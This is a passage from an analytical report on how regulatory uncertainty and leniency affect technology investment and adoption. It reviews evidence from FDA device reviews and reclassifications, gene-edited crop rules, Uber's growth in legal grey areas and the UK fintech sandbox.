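Share prices offer weak evidence that investors valued leniency more than certainty. The 2007 ruling pointed towards a clear, strict rule, and shares in 22 cloud companies fell by about 0.5% over two days, after adjusting for the market. The 2008 reversal pointed towards a lenient rule, and shares in 25 companies rose by 1.2% to 1.4%. If investors had mainly wanted certainty, shares should have risen after the 2007 ruling. But that ruling matched earlier decisions, so investors learned little from it, and the small fall may have been due to chance.

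France and Germany look like a natural comparison, since French courts ruled clearly on online video recorders and German courts did not. In November 2008 a Paris court ruled against one such service, Wizzgo, and ordered it to pay more than €440,000. Wizzgo and similar French services shut down. German courts issued conflicting rulings on two such services for years, and both stayed open.

Lerner and Rafert found that, after the rulings, venture investment in cloud companies fell relative to the rest of the EU by about $2.0 million a quarter in France and $0.5 million in Germany. But neither country had any such investment in the years they examined before the rulings, so it could not have fallen in absolute terms. With sums this small, one or two deals could have changed the result. The French case does show that a clear prohibition can end a service immediately.

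### Whether leniency lasts

One reply to the case for leniency is that a lenient rule may not survive the first serious accident. A firm that expects the government to overreact will hesitate to invest, and it can't protect itself by being careful, because the accident may be a rival's. In September 2026, for example, President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" but ended the month by signing a safety accord with AI executives, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. (The accord was voluntary.)

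Courts can also withdraw leniency even when there has been no accident. The video-streaming company Aereo set up in New York and designed its service around the Cablevision ruling. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Aereo infringed copyright, which made the limits of the law uncertain again.

To see how much this threat should matter, suppose the project in the worked example pays 16 a year under a light rule, but an accident would bring in a permanent strict rule that cuts the payment to 8, starting in the year of the accident. If the chance of an accident is p each year, the project is worth (16 + 72p) / (0.1 + p) today. At a 10% yearly chance, it is worth 116, so the firm still expects a profit of 16 after spending 100. If the accident would instead bring a ban, the project is worth 16(1 − p) / (0.1 + p), or 72 at the same 10% chance, and the firm doesn't invest.

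| What follows an accident | The firm invests if the yearly chance of an accident is below | The firm prefers the light rule to a permanent compromise paying 12 if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| A strict rule, under which the project pays 8 | 21% | 8% |
| A ban, under which the project pays nothing | 5% | 3% |

Waiting doesn't help the firm in either case. After a year without an accident, it faces the same risk as before and has lost a year's income. So temporary leniency can still bring prompt investment if an accident is unlikely or the reaction to one would probably be mild. The threat matters even less for technology that a firm can easily stop using. Strict rules can also become stricter after an accident. But if lenient rules make accidents more common, and the public would demand a ban after one, leniency could discourage investment.

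Thierer proposes relying on existing law when something goes wrong, so that an accident leads to a lawsuit rather than new restrictions. The CompuServe and Prodigy cases show a weakness in that plan, since courts that apply old law to a new technology may contradict one another.

A statute can offer a firmer commitment, and Section 230 has lasted 30 years, but Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Section 230* coverage that courts have steadily weakened it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give platforms immunity from being sued. Masnick thinks the law's main benefit was that courts dismissed weak cases at the earliest stage. If they stop, a platform could win a case and still have to pay for years of litigation.

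## The case that unclear rules can speed adoption

Some economists, management scholars and lawyers argue that doubt about the rules can make firms act sooner. Advocates of clear rules and advocates of lenient ones both see such doubt as a burden, though they disagree about how heavy it is. The evidence that doubt can speed firms up comes from several industries, but much of it concerns research and other small commitments rather than large investments.

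### Reasons to move before the rules are settled

A small investment now can give a firm the chance to make a larger one later, which economists call a growth option. The project in the worked example costs 100 and pays 16 a year under a light rule or 8 under a strict one. Suppose the firm must first run a year-long pilot that costs 20, and the regulator will announce the rule as the pilot ends. If the rule is light, the firm launches and gains 60. If it is strict, the firm drops the project and loses only the cost of the pilot. An even chance of gaining 60 in a year is worth 27.3 today, which is more than the pilot costs, so the pilot is worth running.

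If the regulator had already chosen the compromise, under which the project pays 12, a launch next year would be worth only 18.2 today. That is less than the pilot costs, so the firm would do nothing.

| What the project may pay each year | Value today of being able to launch in a year | Value after paying for the pilot | Does the firm run the pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for certain | 18.2 | −1.8 | No |
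| 16 or 8 | 27.3 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 20 or 4 | 45.5 | 25.5 | Yes |
| 16 for certain | 54.5 | 34.5 | Yes |

Greater uncertainty about the rule makes a pilot more valuable, because the firm gains if the rule is favorable and can drop the project if it isn't. Yet the same uncertainty led the firm in the worked example to delay spending 100. The effect depends on how much a firm must risk before it learns the rule, so we expect unclear rules to encourage pilots and research but hold back factories. The last row of the table shows that a clear, light rule is better still. Uncertainty helps here only when compared with a clear rule that makes the project barely profitable or unprofitable.

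Competition gives firms another reason to invest early. Suppose two firms want the site for the project in the worked example, and each would have an even chance of getting it if both waited. That halves the value of waiting to 13.6, below the 20 from investing at once, so each would try to invest first. But where regulators take longer to review the first product of a new kind, as they do with US medical devices, a firm may prefer to let a rival go first.

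Long building times can also make waiting expensive. A power company that waits two years for a rule before starting a five-year build loses two years of sales, and those may be the most profitable years if electricity is scarce then. Starting early is also less risky if the company can stop partway, because a strict rule would then cost it only what it had spent so far.

### Growing in a legal grey area

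Firms can also try to change the rule. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes firms whose business plans rely heavily on getting the law changed. Some of these firms start serving customers without asking regulators, try to grow "too big to ban", and then call on their customers for political support.

Uber is the best-known example. Most US cities regulated taxis heavily, often by requiring special licences and issuing very few, so it was unclear whether Uber's business was legal. By the time New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on its growth in 2015, Uber had many riders it could mobilise. In a 2016 draft of their article, Barry and Pollman describe how Uber offered free rides to people willing to protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait for a car and then directed users to a petition. City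 Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan, at least for a time.

It is hard to say how much of Uber's growth was due to unclear rules. Barry and Pollman's examples include firms facing clear but unfavourable laws, such as Tesla, which wanted to sell cars directly to customers in states that prohibited carmakers from doing so. They also observe that a determined entrepreneur can often "manufacture a legal gray area", and that a credible promise not to enforce a law is as useful to such a firm as repealing it. Uber mainly needed officials not to enforce the taxi rules against it, which is a form of leniency. A city that had clearly permitted Uber from the start would probably have had the service at least as soon, so legal uncertainty helped Uber only compared with a clear, enforced ban.

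Uber is also one of the successes. Napster and Aereo went bankrupt after losing in court. ResponsibleOhio spent more than $20 million on a failed ballot initiative to legalise marijuana in Ohio and give the group's backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use. According to Pollman and Barry, the strategy favours well-funded start-ups with mass appeal, especially when they challenge state and local laws through politics instead of in court. A company that sells diagnostic software to a few hundred hospitals doesn't have a comparable number of voters to call on for support.

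### Green innovation by polluting firms

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Wang's *Waiting or Acting*, a *Management Science* article about US companies that release toxic chemicals. It covers 2000 to 2020 and measures uncertainty by counting articles in eight newspapers that mention uncertainty, regulation and the climate or environment. When uncertainty rose, the companies did more research and filed more green patents.

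Uncertainty and patents could rise together for other reasons, such as growing public concern about the climate. Wang therefore used only the changes in uncertainty predicted by political polarization two years earlier, measured by votes on environmental bills in the House of Representatives. This method works only if polarization affects patents through uncertainty alone. If polarization also changes how strict companies expect future rules to be, as it might, the method would mix the effect of expected strictness with that of uncertainty.

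The effects are modest. In one analysis that did not use the polarization method, a typical rise in uncertainty was associated with about 4% more green patents after one year and 7% more after two. Citations to those patents, a rough sign of their quality, rose by about 13% and 15%. When Wang used polarization and adjusted for public attention to climate change, the number of patents still rose, but Wang detected no increase in their citations or economic value. Companies may have filed more patents without producing more inventions of much value.

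Patents are also cheap compared with new equipment. Wang detected no effect of uncertainty on whether companies modified their plant equipment, but found weak signs that under uncertainty they substituted raw materials more often and changed their operating practices less often. This fits the growth-option argument, in which a firm pays for research to be ready and delays large investments.

Wang also used a difference-in-differences comparison based on the Affordable Clean Energy rule, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in August 2018 to replace the Clean Power Plan. The new rule set no numerical emissions limit and left states to write standards for individual power plants. Wang compared companies that owned affected plants with other companies that reported greenhouse gas emissions, before and after the proposal. The affected companies' annual reports began to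 mention regulatory uncertainty much more often, and *Waiting or Acting* concludes that the results again fit the growth-option view. But the proposal also changed how strict the rules were likely to be, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

*Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firm Pollutant Emissions*, a related working paper (Wang, 2022), suggests that companies may also act under uncertainty because enforcement is tougher. When uncertainty was high, heavy polluters were more likely to face EPA penalties and had higher compliance costs. Toxic emissions fell in these periods, but companies also closed some of their polluting plants, which does not count as adopting technology.

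The working paper includes a model in which uncertainty makes companies install pollution controls sooner, but the model appears to contain an algebraic error. In the paper, companies install controls once the cost of polluting reaches β/(1 + β) times the break-even level, where β is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty rises. That is below break-even, so companies would install controls at a loss. The standard solution is β/(β − 1) times the break-even level, which rises with uncertainty, so the corrected model predicts that companies will wait.

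The data cover only public companies, which can usually raise money more easily than small private ones. Wang found that even among these companies, emissions fell less at those short of money. A small firm might well respond to the same uncertainty by doing nothing.

Other researchers have found the opposite effect on research. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about US climate policy reduced investment and research more at firms with greater exposure to climate change. (Gavriilidis also created the newspaper index that Wang used.) Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues, in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, found that it reduced innovation in carbon-intensive US industries. Mengyu Wang, Jeffrey Wurgler and Hong Zhang, in *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*,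 found that Chinese firms did less green research and applied for fewer green patents when government subsidies became less predictable. The Chinese result is easy to reconcile with *Waiting or Acting*, since a doubtful subsidy makes green research less attractive while a possible penalty makes it more attractive. The two US results are harder to reconcile with it, so researchers still disagree about the direction of the effect, even for cheap research.

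### Fintech ventures and cryptocurrency

A survey of small financial technology firms in early 2017 comes closer to measuring adoption. Several governments were then planning rules for cryptocurrencies, but few had introduced any. The researchers asked firms how concerned they were about future taxes, restrictions and bans on their use of blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. They also asked how far each firm had got, on a five-step scale from not considering blockchain to having adopted it.

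Among the 108 ventures in the final sample, those more concerned about regulatory uncertainty had gone further in adopting the technology. After controlling for factors such as managers' support and pressure from trading partners, the researchers found that a one-unit rise in their uncertainty score was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a step on the adoption scale. They concluded that ventures adopt early to gain an advantage over rivals while the technology is still unregulated.

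The survey questions measured worry, however, and adoption itself could cause worry. A venture that has built its product on blockchain has much more reason to fear a ban than one that has never considered using it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If it explains the result, unclear rules may have had no effect on adoption, or even a negative one.

The sample is also very selective. The researchers contacted 40,000 firms from a commercial database and received 64 complete responses, a rate of about 0.2%. They got 28 more from 933 firms listed in start-up directories and 19 from online communities. The sample includes some firms that had rejected blockchain or never considered it. But ventures that had adopted it and failed could not answer, and firms with no interest in it had little reason to.

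The finding also depended on the statistical method. With ordinary regression, the estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the small sample. They also didn't measure how much the ventures had spent on blockchain or how much of that they could recover, so the survey can't show whether uncertainty encouraged large commitments or cheap experiments.

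### German power companies

Electricity generation is a harder test, because power plants are expensive and companies cannot move them if the rules turn out badly. *Regulatory Uncertainty*, by Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), is a case study covering 80% of the German power generation industry when the future of the EU's carbon market was in doubt. They found that companies did not necessarily postpone their investments.

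According to Hoffmann and colleagues, companies wanted to secure resources that would help them compete, make better use of resources they already had, and relieve outside pressure to act. The first motive is a form of pre-emption. For example, a company might buy a good site because a rival could take it before the carbon rules were settled.

The study covers 80% of the industry, so it can't have missed many large generators, but it would miss companies that uncertainty kept out of the industry. It also can't show how much the generators would have invested under settled rules, which may have been more than they did. The study is therefore good evidence that large investments can continue under uncertainty, but only weak evidence that uncertainty speeds them up.

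A later survey found that uncertainty did delay some investment in Germany. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies’ investments in Germany* (2017) reports that 9.1% of companies surveyed by the Cologne Institute for Economic Research had postponed investment because of energy policy, as had 36.2% of those with annual turnover above €50 million. These figures don't support the idea that size protects a firm from uncertainty, though large companies may simply have more projects to postpone.

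### Doubt as a condition of learning

Some legal doubt may also help regulators write better rules. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers can't settle every question about AI in advance, and that limited doubt is necessary for learning. Their example is a small company that makes recruitment software, which the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The company has to turn broad requirements such as human oversight into specific design choices and tests. If it does this with a regulator's help, the regulator learns which tests are practical. A report on the results can inform other firms and, eventually, changes to the law.

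Deckenbrunnen and colleagues worry that detailed standards written too early will not suit later AI systems, so regulators will have to keep adding to them. They still want legal certainty in the long run and say their argument does not justify deliberately vague laws. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) makes the related argument that lawbreaking by companies like Uber is an opportunity for democratic feedback.

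The main objection is that small firms bear much of the burden of learning what unclear rules require. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that the organisations that have to comply do most of the work of producing evidence, and they warn that companies with more money and expertise can shape technical standards to suit themselves. A large company can pay lawyers to compare several readings of a rule, while a small one that guesses wrong may have to rebuild its only product.

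Firms also have a reason to wait for others to work out how to comply. Suppose it costs €200,000 to find an acceptable way to test recruitment software, and the regulator then publishes the answer. Later firms get it free, so each firm would prefer another to go first. Uncertainty about the rules could then delay both adoption and learning. Regulators can reduce this problem by sharing the cost, and the AI Act gives small firms priority in supervised testing schemes. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues do not measure whether uncertainty speeds adoption, and they cite surveys in which it made companies hesitate to invest.

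Regulators may also be able to learn without leaving firms in much doubt. A regulator could publish a provisional test, promise not to penalise firms that pass it, and set a date for revising it. Firms would then know what the law currently required, though not what it would require after the revision.

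## Medical technology and gene-edited crops

Firms sometimes submit a medical device to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the agency has decided how to evaluate it, so researchers can use FDA records to measure the burden of unclear requirements. The FDA has also moved some types of device into classes with lighter requirements, which helps show how much of a burden the heavier ones were.

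The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally have to provide clinical evidence and wait for approval. Makers of Class II devices typically only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most makers of Class I devices just register their facility.

### The first device of its type

*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk device of a new type spends 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in FDA review than devices that follow it. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) describes the data behind an earlier version of the research, which covered 847 approved devices that firms submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA had sorted these into 249 narrow product codes, such as the one for drug-eluting stents (tubes that hold an artery open and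 release a drug).

Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one submitted after the FDA approved the first. The 34% is a logarithmic estimate, which converts to about 40%. Almost all of the extra review time was for the first device. When Stern excluded the first devices, a device's place in the queue had no detectable effect on its review time.

Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, each later place in the queue was associated with a review about 2% longer. Stern thinks the patterns differ because new drugs go through a standard series of trials, while doctors implant or use devices in hundreds of ways, so the FDA often can't say in advance what evidence it will want. In 2002, for example, Acorn Cardiovascular believed the FDA was close to approving its device for shrinking enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three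 more years and cost $30 million.

The first device of a type could also take longer because reviewers have to learn how it works. To separate this from doubt about what evidence to submit, Stern looked at cases where the FDA gave a familiar technology a new product code. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned models under new codes, including a group with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Reviewers already understood the technology in the first device under each of these codes.

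Stern sorted heart devices into eight groups by function, such as pacemakers, stents and replacement valves. Being first in a product code added 5.3 to 7.2 months to a review, even after Stern accounted for whether the device was the first in its functional group. Being first in a functional group had no detectable effect of its own, and Stern concluded that technical novelty explains little of the delay. But only eight devices could be first in a group, so the estimate of that effect is very imprecise. Its margin of error ranges from a review about 12 months shorter to one 10 months longer, so novelty could still matter a great deal.

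If doubt about the evidence causes the delay, reviews should get faster once the FDA explains what evidence it wants. Between 2008 and 2010, the agency published four guidance documents explaining how it would judge heart devices in nine product codes. The guidance for drug-eluting stents came in March 2008, after firms had applied for approval of five such stents and the FDA had approved four. Average review times fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months, depending on the document. Stern matched these devices to similar ones without guidance and estimated a fall of 6.1 months, or 41%.

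This comes close to a test of clarity alone, because firms still had to get the same kind of approval, but the evidence is thin. Firms submitted only 15 of the 64 applications after the guidance came out, and the FDA may have chosen to write guidance for devices that it was already learning to review faster. The later reviews may also look quicker than they were, because Stern's data include only approved devices and the slowest recent applications might still have been under review. The main analysis leaves out applications from after 2007 for that reason, but every application that followed the guidance came after 2007. Guidance can also loosen the requirements, for instance by telling firms that they can skip a test reviewers used to request.

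Stern estimated that having money tied up for an extra 7.2 months costs a firm about 7% of the $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market. Another estimate, that the firm loses about 8% of the device's lifetime revenue, is less reliable because it assumes that a typical device earns 38% of its lifetime revenue in its first three years. Stern took that figure from the share of the device maker Medtronic's 2013 revenue that came from products introduced in the previous three years, which could be quite different.

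Firms that are short of money seem to let others go first. Among makers of heart devices, small private firms with no large parent company accounted for 7% to 17% of the first devices in a code and 14% to 23% of later ones, depending on how Stern defined small firms. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance, and large firms may invent more new types of device. But the difference is what we would expect if the first firm pays to find out what the regulator wants and later firms learn from its experience. The data leave out devices that firms abandoned before approval, so they can't show how many products the delay prevented.

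### Nanomedicine after 2007

Guidance removes doubt, but a regulator can create doubt by promising guidance long before issuing it. In July 2007 an FDA task force reported on nanomedicine, which uses materials measured in billionths of a metre. It concluded that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, but warned that nanoscale materials might change how the FDA regulated a product. The agency promised more specific guidance and published the first draft in June 2011, almost four years later. By Bernanke's reasoning, a promise like this gives firms a strong reason to wait.

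Kwon and colleagues tested whether inventors made less use of new research as a result. They counted how often US patents cited 41,321 papers on nanoscale drug delivery published from 2003 to 2012. Their comparison group was 2,705 papers on synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living things.

They found no statistically significant change in patent citations to papers published in 2008 or 2009. For papers from 2010, 2011 and 2012, their estimates imply that patents cited nanomedicine research about 43%, 57% and 59% less over seven years than the trend in synthetic biology would predict. The fall was concentrated in papers on emerging topics, where firms may have been least sure how the FDA would treat a product.

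The fall was largest for papers from 2012, which is hard to explain because they appeared after the draft guidance. Papers from 2008 spent about their first three years in the period of doubt, so we would expect a larger fall for them. Slow research may be part of the reason, since a patent missing in 2013 could reflect a firm's decision in 2009 not to start a project.

Synthetic biology is also a weak comparison group. It supplied only 6% of the papers, so the estimates are imprecise. For papers from 2010, the fall could be from 4% to 67%. The field covers fuels as well as medicines, and a surge of commercial interest in it would look the same in these data as a slump in nanomedicine. Kwon and colleagues reply that trends in the two fields did not differ significantly before 2007, and that other researchers went on citing nanomedicine papers as often as before. But they found no decline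 in the number of nanomedicine patents after 2007, so inventors may have kept working in the field while drawing less on the newest research.

Kwon and colleagues also looked at applications for the FDA's strictest type of device approval. In the year before the draft guidance, firms submitted three for products with a word beginning with "nano" in their name or description. In the year after, they submitted 15, though the total number of applications did not change notably. A year is too short to develop a high-risk device from scratch, so if the guidance caused the rise, firms must have been holding back products that were nearly ready.

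But these numbers are tiny, and some of the matches may be brand names. The count also covers devices, because the FDA reviews new drugs separately, whereas the papers were about drug delivery. The rise in applications is therefore weak evidence that doubt caused the fall in citations.

### Moving devices into lighter classes

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied a much larger change in FDA requirements. According to a survey by Makower and colleagues, meeting those requirements costs about $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. The FDA sometimes moves a device type to a lower class after learning more about its risks. Rogers compared 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, with similar types that did not move. Rogers also made a separate comparison for types that moved from Class II to Class I, such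 as ventilator tubing.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison |
| New firms filing patents | Up 164% to 284% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | No detectable change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

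Some of these percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. Before a move from Class III to Class II, a typical device type attracted about eight patents and one FDA application a year. The number of firms applying to the FDA for the first time rose by 600%, but that was an increase from one to about seven per decade. The new patents do not appear to be trivial, since later patents cited them two to three times as often as we would otherwise expect.

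Applications to sell devices jumped as soon as the lighter requirements took effect, while patents rose gradually. Rogers suggests that firms had held back finished products because Class III approval was too expensive, and that some devices were already on sale in Europe. Applications are closer to evidence of adoption than patents are, but they don't show how many doctors or patients used the devices.

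The price results are less secure. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023), an earlier version of the study based on one university hospital system, reported that prices fell by 40% after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version uses employer health insurance claims from across the country and finds no such fall, although Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to procedures. The 32% fall after moves to Class I is based on 15 device types, and it shrinks to about 13% when Rogers links devices to procedures differently.

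Injuries fell when the FDA stopped reviewing devices before sale, and Rogers's explanation is that firms became easier to sue. A company that had met Class II requirements could often use that fact as a defence in court, and it lost the defence when its device moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy. Rogers found no improvement when the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, after their makers had already lost this protection. This supports Thierer's idea that lawsuits can partly replace advance approval, at least when the company can afford to pay damages. It also means that the move to Class I was less lenient than it looks, because firms no longer faced review before sale but were easier to sue.

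The moves from Class III to Class II probably made the requirements clearer as well as lighter. Stern writes that firms seeking approval often don't know the criteria until they apply, whereas a Class II applicant can compare its device with one already on the market. Rogers found that applications rose by about 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA reviews and by about 50% among the most experienced. Inexperienced firms were no smaller than others on average, so a shortage of money doesn't easily explain the difference. Some of the growth may therefore have come from firms that could afford Class III approval but didn't know how to get it.

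Firms could not plan for the lighter rules either. Device makers call the FDA's reclassifications unpredictable, and the one for contact lenses took nearly a decade. If firms had expected a reclassification, some might have held back products until it happened. Rogers found no sign of this, since patents and applications in the affected device types followed the same trend as those in similar types until the reclassification.

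The results apply only to established devices that the FDA judged safe enough to move to a lower-risk class. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II less than about 30 years after the technology was introduced tends to increase the share of adverse events that are serious. For newer devices, strict testing can also help adoption by showing doctors which products work. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared the EU with the United States, where testing requirements for devices are stricter. They found signs that the extra testing gave buyers valuable information, and estimated that US policy was close to the best balance between better information and the cost and delay of getting it. In their model, the EU would gain from more testing.

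### Comparing the sizes

Stern measured months of review, Kwon and colleagues measured citations, and Rogers measured patents and applications, so we can't rank their percentages. We can roughly compare Stern's and Rogers's results in money, because both use costs from the survey by Makower and colleagues.

Stern valued a delay of 7.2 months at about $6.7 million, so the 6.1 months saved by guidance would be worth about $5.7 million. That covers only the cost of tying up money. According to Rogers's 2023 version, the survey also found that a delay in Class III approval costs a firm about $1.3 million a month in expenses such as clinical trials, which would add $7.9 million over 6.1 months. On these figures, clear guidance saves the maker of a high-risk device up to $13.6 million, while moving the device to Class II saves about $51 million, nearly four times as much.

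This calculation leaves out sales lost during the delay, and its cost figures come from device makers, most of them young companies, reporting on their own regulator. It still suggests that heavy requirements hold back established types of device more than unclear requirements do. For a new type of device, guidance may be the only safe way to speed things up, since the FDA can explain what evidence it wants without requiring less of it.

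A long review is expensive even when firms know exactly how long it will take. A patent's term runs from the date of filing, so every extra month of assessment leaves a firm with one month less of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model of the EU's device rules that starts from this fact, in which a three-year patent extension for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the modeled loss comes from delay and would remain if the rules were perfectly clear.

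### Gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species, so in many countries it was unclear whether edited crops fell under laws written for genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Kwon and colleagues cite a 2015 article by Jones, who argued that this uncertainty could stifle investment in gene editing. Argentina and the EU settled the question in opposite ways.

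In 2015, Argentina became the first country to adopt a procedure for deciding whether gene-edited crops fall under GMO law. A developer asks the authorities whether its plant contains a new combination of genetic material, such as an inserted gene from another species. If it doesn't, the plant is exempt. Developers can ask while they are still designing the plant and get a provisional answer before they spend much money.

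In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that crops made with newer techniques for altering genes are subject to GMO law. It kept an exemption for older methods with a long safety record, such as exposing seeds to radiation. A company that wanted to sell a gene-edited crop in the EU now knew it would need a full risk assessment and approval, and would have to label and trace the product.

Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020), in *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*, reviewed the first four years of Argentina's procedure. Most of the gene-edited products came from small and medium-sized companies and public research institutions, whereas large multinationals had dominated the country's GMO approvals. They also covered a wider range of species and traits than the GMOs, and seemed to be moving from the laboratory towards the market much faster.

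Argentina's GMO procedure was well established too, so the contrast suggests that lighter requirements did more than clearer ones to attract the smaller developers. But gene editing is cheaper and easier than older genetic engineering, and small laboratories might have taken it up even under GMO law. The researchers called their analysis preliminary, and some of them worked for the Argentine regulator. Their cases show what developers planned to sell, which may differ from what farmers plant.

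In the EU, by contrast, regulators had not approved a single gene-edited crop for farming by the end of 2025, so legal clarity was evidently not enough to bring these crops into European fields. The 2018 ruling may not be the main reason, though, because developers would probably have expected weaker demand in Europe under any rule. Argentine farmers had been growing genetically modified soybeans since the 1990s, while European farmers grew only one modified crop, a type of maize, and many EU governments had banned even that. The EU's strictness may also have discouraged some developers in Argentina, which exports crops to Europe. If so, the difference between the two places is smaller than the full effect of the EU's rules.

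The EU's answer also turned out not to be permanent. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that GMO law was poorly suited to some of the new techniques, and in 2023 it proposed lighter rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The deal would exempt plants from most GMO requirements if conventional breeding could also have produced their genetic changes, and keep other edited plants under GMO law.

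Under the deal, the law starts to apply two years after it enters into force, so developers in the EU still faced the strict rules in 2026. They also had a better reason to wait than in 2018, because a company that applied at once might pay for an approval it would soon no longer need.

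## Fintech sandboxes and drone permissions

Regulators that aren't ready to write a general rule can still give permission to one firm or one operation at a time. The UK's financial regulator has done this since 2016 for firms testing new products, and the US aviation regulator has done it since 2014 for businesses that fly drones. A firm that gets permission learns what the regulator will accept and sometimes operates under easier terms than usual, while the rules for everyone else stay the same.

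In the worked example, a firm that learned today whether its project would pay 16 or 8 a year would have an even chance of gaining 60, so a personal answer today is worth 30. If a general rule is a year away, waiting for it is worth 27.3, so the personal answer adds only 2.7. If the rule is five years away, the firm's best alternative is to invest now for an expected gain of 20, so the personal answer adds 10. Case-by-case permission is therefore most useful when a general rule is a long way off, provided that firms can get permission quickly and cheaply.

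### How the UK sandbox works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. In a sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

A firm goes through the following steps, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*.

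1. The firm applies, and has to show that its product is genuinely new, would benefit consumers and needs the FCA's help. An initial check takes two to three weeks. A panel of senior officials then takes another eight to 12 weeks to decide, and the firm can't appeal.
2. If the panel accepts the firm, a case officer spends about four weeks helping it plan the test.
3. A firm that doesn't yet have the FCA's permission to do business applies for a restricted authorisation, which may limit how many customers it can serve. An FCA timetable allows six to 12 months for this.
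4. The firm tests its product on real customers for about six months.
5. The firm sends the FCA a final report, and can then apply to have the restrictions lifted.

At these speeds, a start-up that needs a restricted authorisation will usually wait more than a year before it can sell to the general public.

During that time, FCA staff may give the firm an "informal steer" on how the rules apply, but the firm relies on this at its own risk because the FCA can change its view. The FCA can also give individual guidance, which is more formal and sets out how it would interpret its rules for that test.

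The FCA's sandbox gives firms limited relief from the rules. The regulator can waive or modify its own rules for a test, but not national or international law, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox* page. It can also promise not to discipline a firm over the test, though the firm remains liable to its customers.

In the sandbox's first year, the FCA mostly used restricted authorisations, which are easier to get than full ones because the test is small. But it also imposed extra requirements on some firms, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). One firm guaranteed to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value, and the FCA made it hold more capital than the ordinary rules required. Most firms testing automated financial advice had to have a qualified adviser check the advice.

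Many of the firms that wanted to underwrite insurance couldn't meet the entry requirements, even for a small test. Knowing exactly what the FCA wanted wasn't enough to let them underwrite, though they could still sell policies backed by an established insurer. Other firms had the FCA's support but couldn't open a bank account, partly because banks worried about money laundering.

Participants also get a mark of approval, since investors know that the FCA has looked at the product. The FCA tells firms not to apply just for an endorsement, which suggests that some firms apply for that reason.

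### What participants gained

*The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), the FCA's own evaluation, reported encouraging results. On average, the FCA decided authorisation requests from insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox in about 60% of the usual time, though that figure leaves out the weeks of help those firms received before they applied. Of the 24 firms that tested products in the first group, 76% were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57% of the firms that the FCA had turned down. But that gap amounts to only four or five firms. The FCA had also chosen the applicants with the most convincing plans, and they might have survived more often even without help.

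To reduce this problem, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, compared firms that had just entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. They could do this because the FCA admitted firms in groups several months apart. They followed 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019. On average, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising capital in any quarter, and entering the sandbox raised that chance by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. The amount of capital raised went up by about 15%. A comparison with 158 similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result.

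The 15% estimate is less reliable than the direction of the effect. If the chance of a deal rises by half and deals stay the same size, firms should raise about 50% more money, not 15% more. The lower figure comes from using the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, but firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters. With so many zeros, the estimate depends on whether the researchers count money in dollars or thousands of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues also found a positive effect with two methods that handle zeros better, so some increase seems likely.

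Hellmann and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They started with the 111 firms that the FCA admitted between 2016 and 2019, then left out older firms and those with missing data. They matched each remaining firm with a high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. That left 46 pairs for comparing size and 38 for comparing fundraising.

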